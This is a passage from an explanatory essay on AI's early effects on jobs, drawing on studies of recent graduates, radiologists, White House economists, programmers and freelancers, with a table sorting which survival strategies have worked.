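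*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked instead at unemployment in June, July and August 2026. It used the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly, even when the count included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

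This result is compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a hotel job is not unemployed. In the ADP records, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the job losses in more exposed ones, so total employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent. As after the rise of Chinese imports, newcomers seem to be doing most of the adjusting, which spares established workers but may leave newcomers in jobs they would not have chosen.

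*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve economists, found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on employment had so far been small and mixed.

### Radiologists and White House economists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the work within five or ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet radiologists are so scarce that some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month.

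The article's explanation is that reading a scan is only one task in a radiologist's job. Radiologists also compare the scan with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, explain the result to others and sign the report. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* that most jobs are bundles of tasks that someone has to perform together. But an aging population also needs more scans, so bundling may explain only part of why radiologists have done well.

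Jason Furman doubts that bundling would save most of the jobs at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which he chaired from 2013 to 2017. The council had about 35 staff, and Furman (2026) argues in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did then. They would attend meetings, talk to Congress and the press, and test their ideas on other economists, while AI did most of the analysis and drafting.

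Furman estimates that AI could do 95 percent of his work as a junior member of the Council of Economic Advisers in the 1990s, but not his later work as its chair, because a chair spends most of the day with other people. He thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, who organize meetings and build coalitions, are probably safer than some senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers. By his account, seniority protects people mainly when it involves working with others.

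This is one manager's judgment, and nobody has tried running the council this way. The reaction was mostly negative, including from Furman's former colleagues. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) reports some of the replies.

But if Furman is right, an employer can rearrange the tasks bundled into a job without separating them completely. Instead of 35 people who each do some analysis and attend some meetings, the council could have ten who mostly attend meetings. All 35 would stay busy only if the White House wanted about three and a half times as much economic advice. Furman says that reproducing the council's old work is different from deciding what it should do in the future, and a larger staff with AI might find many useful things to do.

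### Programmers

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, and researchers can count much of what they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

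Writing code is only one step toward a release. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code and test it. Programmers who do these other steps can gain, as Gans and Goldfarb's lawyer did when AI took over the research. Whether they all keep their jobs depends on how much software people want. If each developer can produce 30 percent more releases, 77 developers can do the work that 100 did before, so all 100 are still needed only if customers want at least 30 percent more releases. The disappointing downloads suggest that demand may not grow as fast as supply.

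The first version of the ADP study found that by July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, which probably explains part of the fall. But the broader employment shortfall among young workers in occupations exposed to AI remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer jobs, so it is not limited to the technology industry.

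Base pay for the young developers who remained grew somewhat faster than older developers' base pay after ChatGPT's release, though the difference had narrowed by June 2026. The faster growth is weak evidence that they were doing well, because average pay also rises when a firm stops hiring its lowest-paid beginners.

Freelance programmers faced more competition for fewer jobs. Posts for software and web development fell by about 21 percent in Demirci and colleagues' data. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that competition rose most in programming, because AI made it easier for freelancers from other fields to enter. A writer who learned to program with ChatGPT's help therefore had to compete with many others who had done the same.

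Programmers with more specialized skills did better. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes Teutloff and colleagues' finding that in work that AI complements, such as building machine-learning systems, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Chin and colleagues report that between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, web development's share of Upwork posts fell by 2 percentage points and mobile development's rose by 2.3. Some web developers may have switched to mobile apps, or clients may have started asking for apps instead of websites.

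### Which means of survival have worked

The table sorts the evidence by the ways in which small firms have survived.

| Means of survival | Evidence that it works | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Selling something AI does less well | Freelance video work gained share, and radiologists are scarce | The protection lasts only until AI improves |
| Being better than other people at the same work | Experienced employees kept their jobs | The best-rated freelancers lost most |
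| Customers who prefer human work | Little direct evidence | Clients quickly stopped hiring many writers and translators |
| Working with AI | Clients offer more for projects that involve AI | Pay per contract for generative AI work fell |
| Moving to other work | Less exposed occupations hired more young people | Newcomers crowded into freelance programming |
| Charging less | Cheaper freelancers won a larger share of contracts | AI cost businesses about 3 cents for each dollar of labor it replaced |

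Scarce compute did not protect freelancers either, because translating a text or writing a short article takes so little of it. A business that pays 3 cents for AI to do work a person would do for a dollar would have no reason to go back to people unless demand for chips pushed prices up many times over.

### Results from weaker AI

For most of the period these researchers studied, AI was not yet better than people at most paid tasks. The data used by Hui et al. and Demirci et al. end in 2023, when ChatGPT often made up facts and could not carry out a long project by itself. The payroll study runs to June 2026, but most of the years it covers came before AI agents could do a day's skilled work. None of these studies can test whether people would keep their jobs if AI were better at everything.

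The losses of freelance writers and translators are better evidence of how workers would fare against broadly superior AI than the steady employment of experienced staff. The freelancers lost work to AI that was still unreliable, and better AI is unlikely to bring most of it back. Experienced employees kept their jobs while employers still needed them for things AI could not do, so they had an absolute advantage in part of their work and did not have to depend on comparative advantage. Hand-loom weavers were in a similar position in the 1790s, when machines had taken over spinning but not weaving, and their pay was at its peak.
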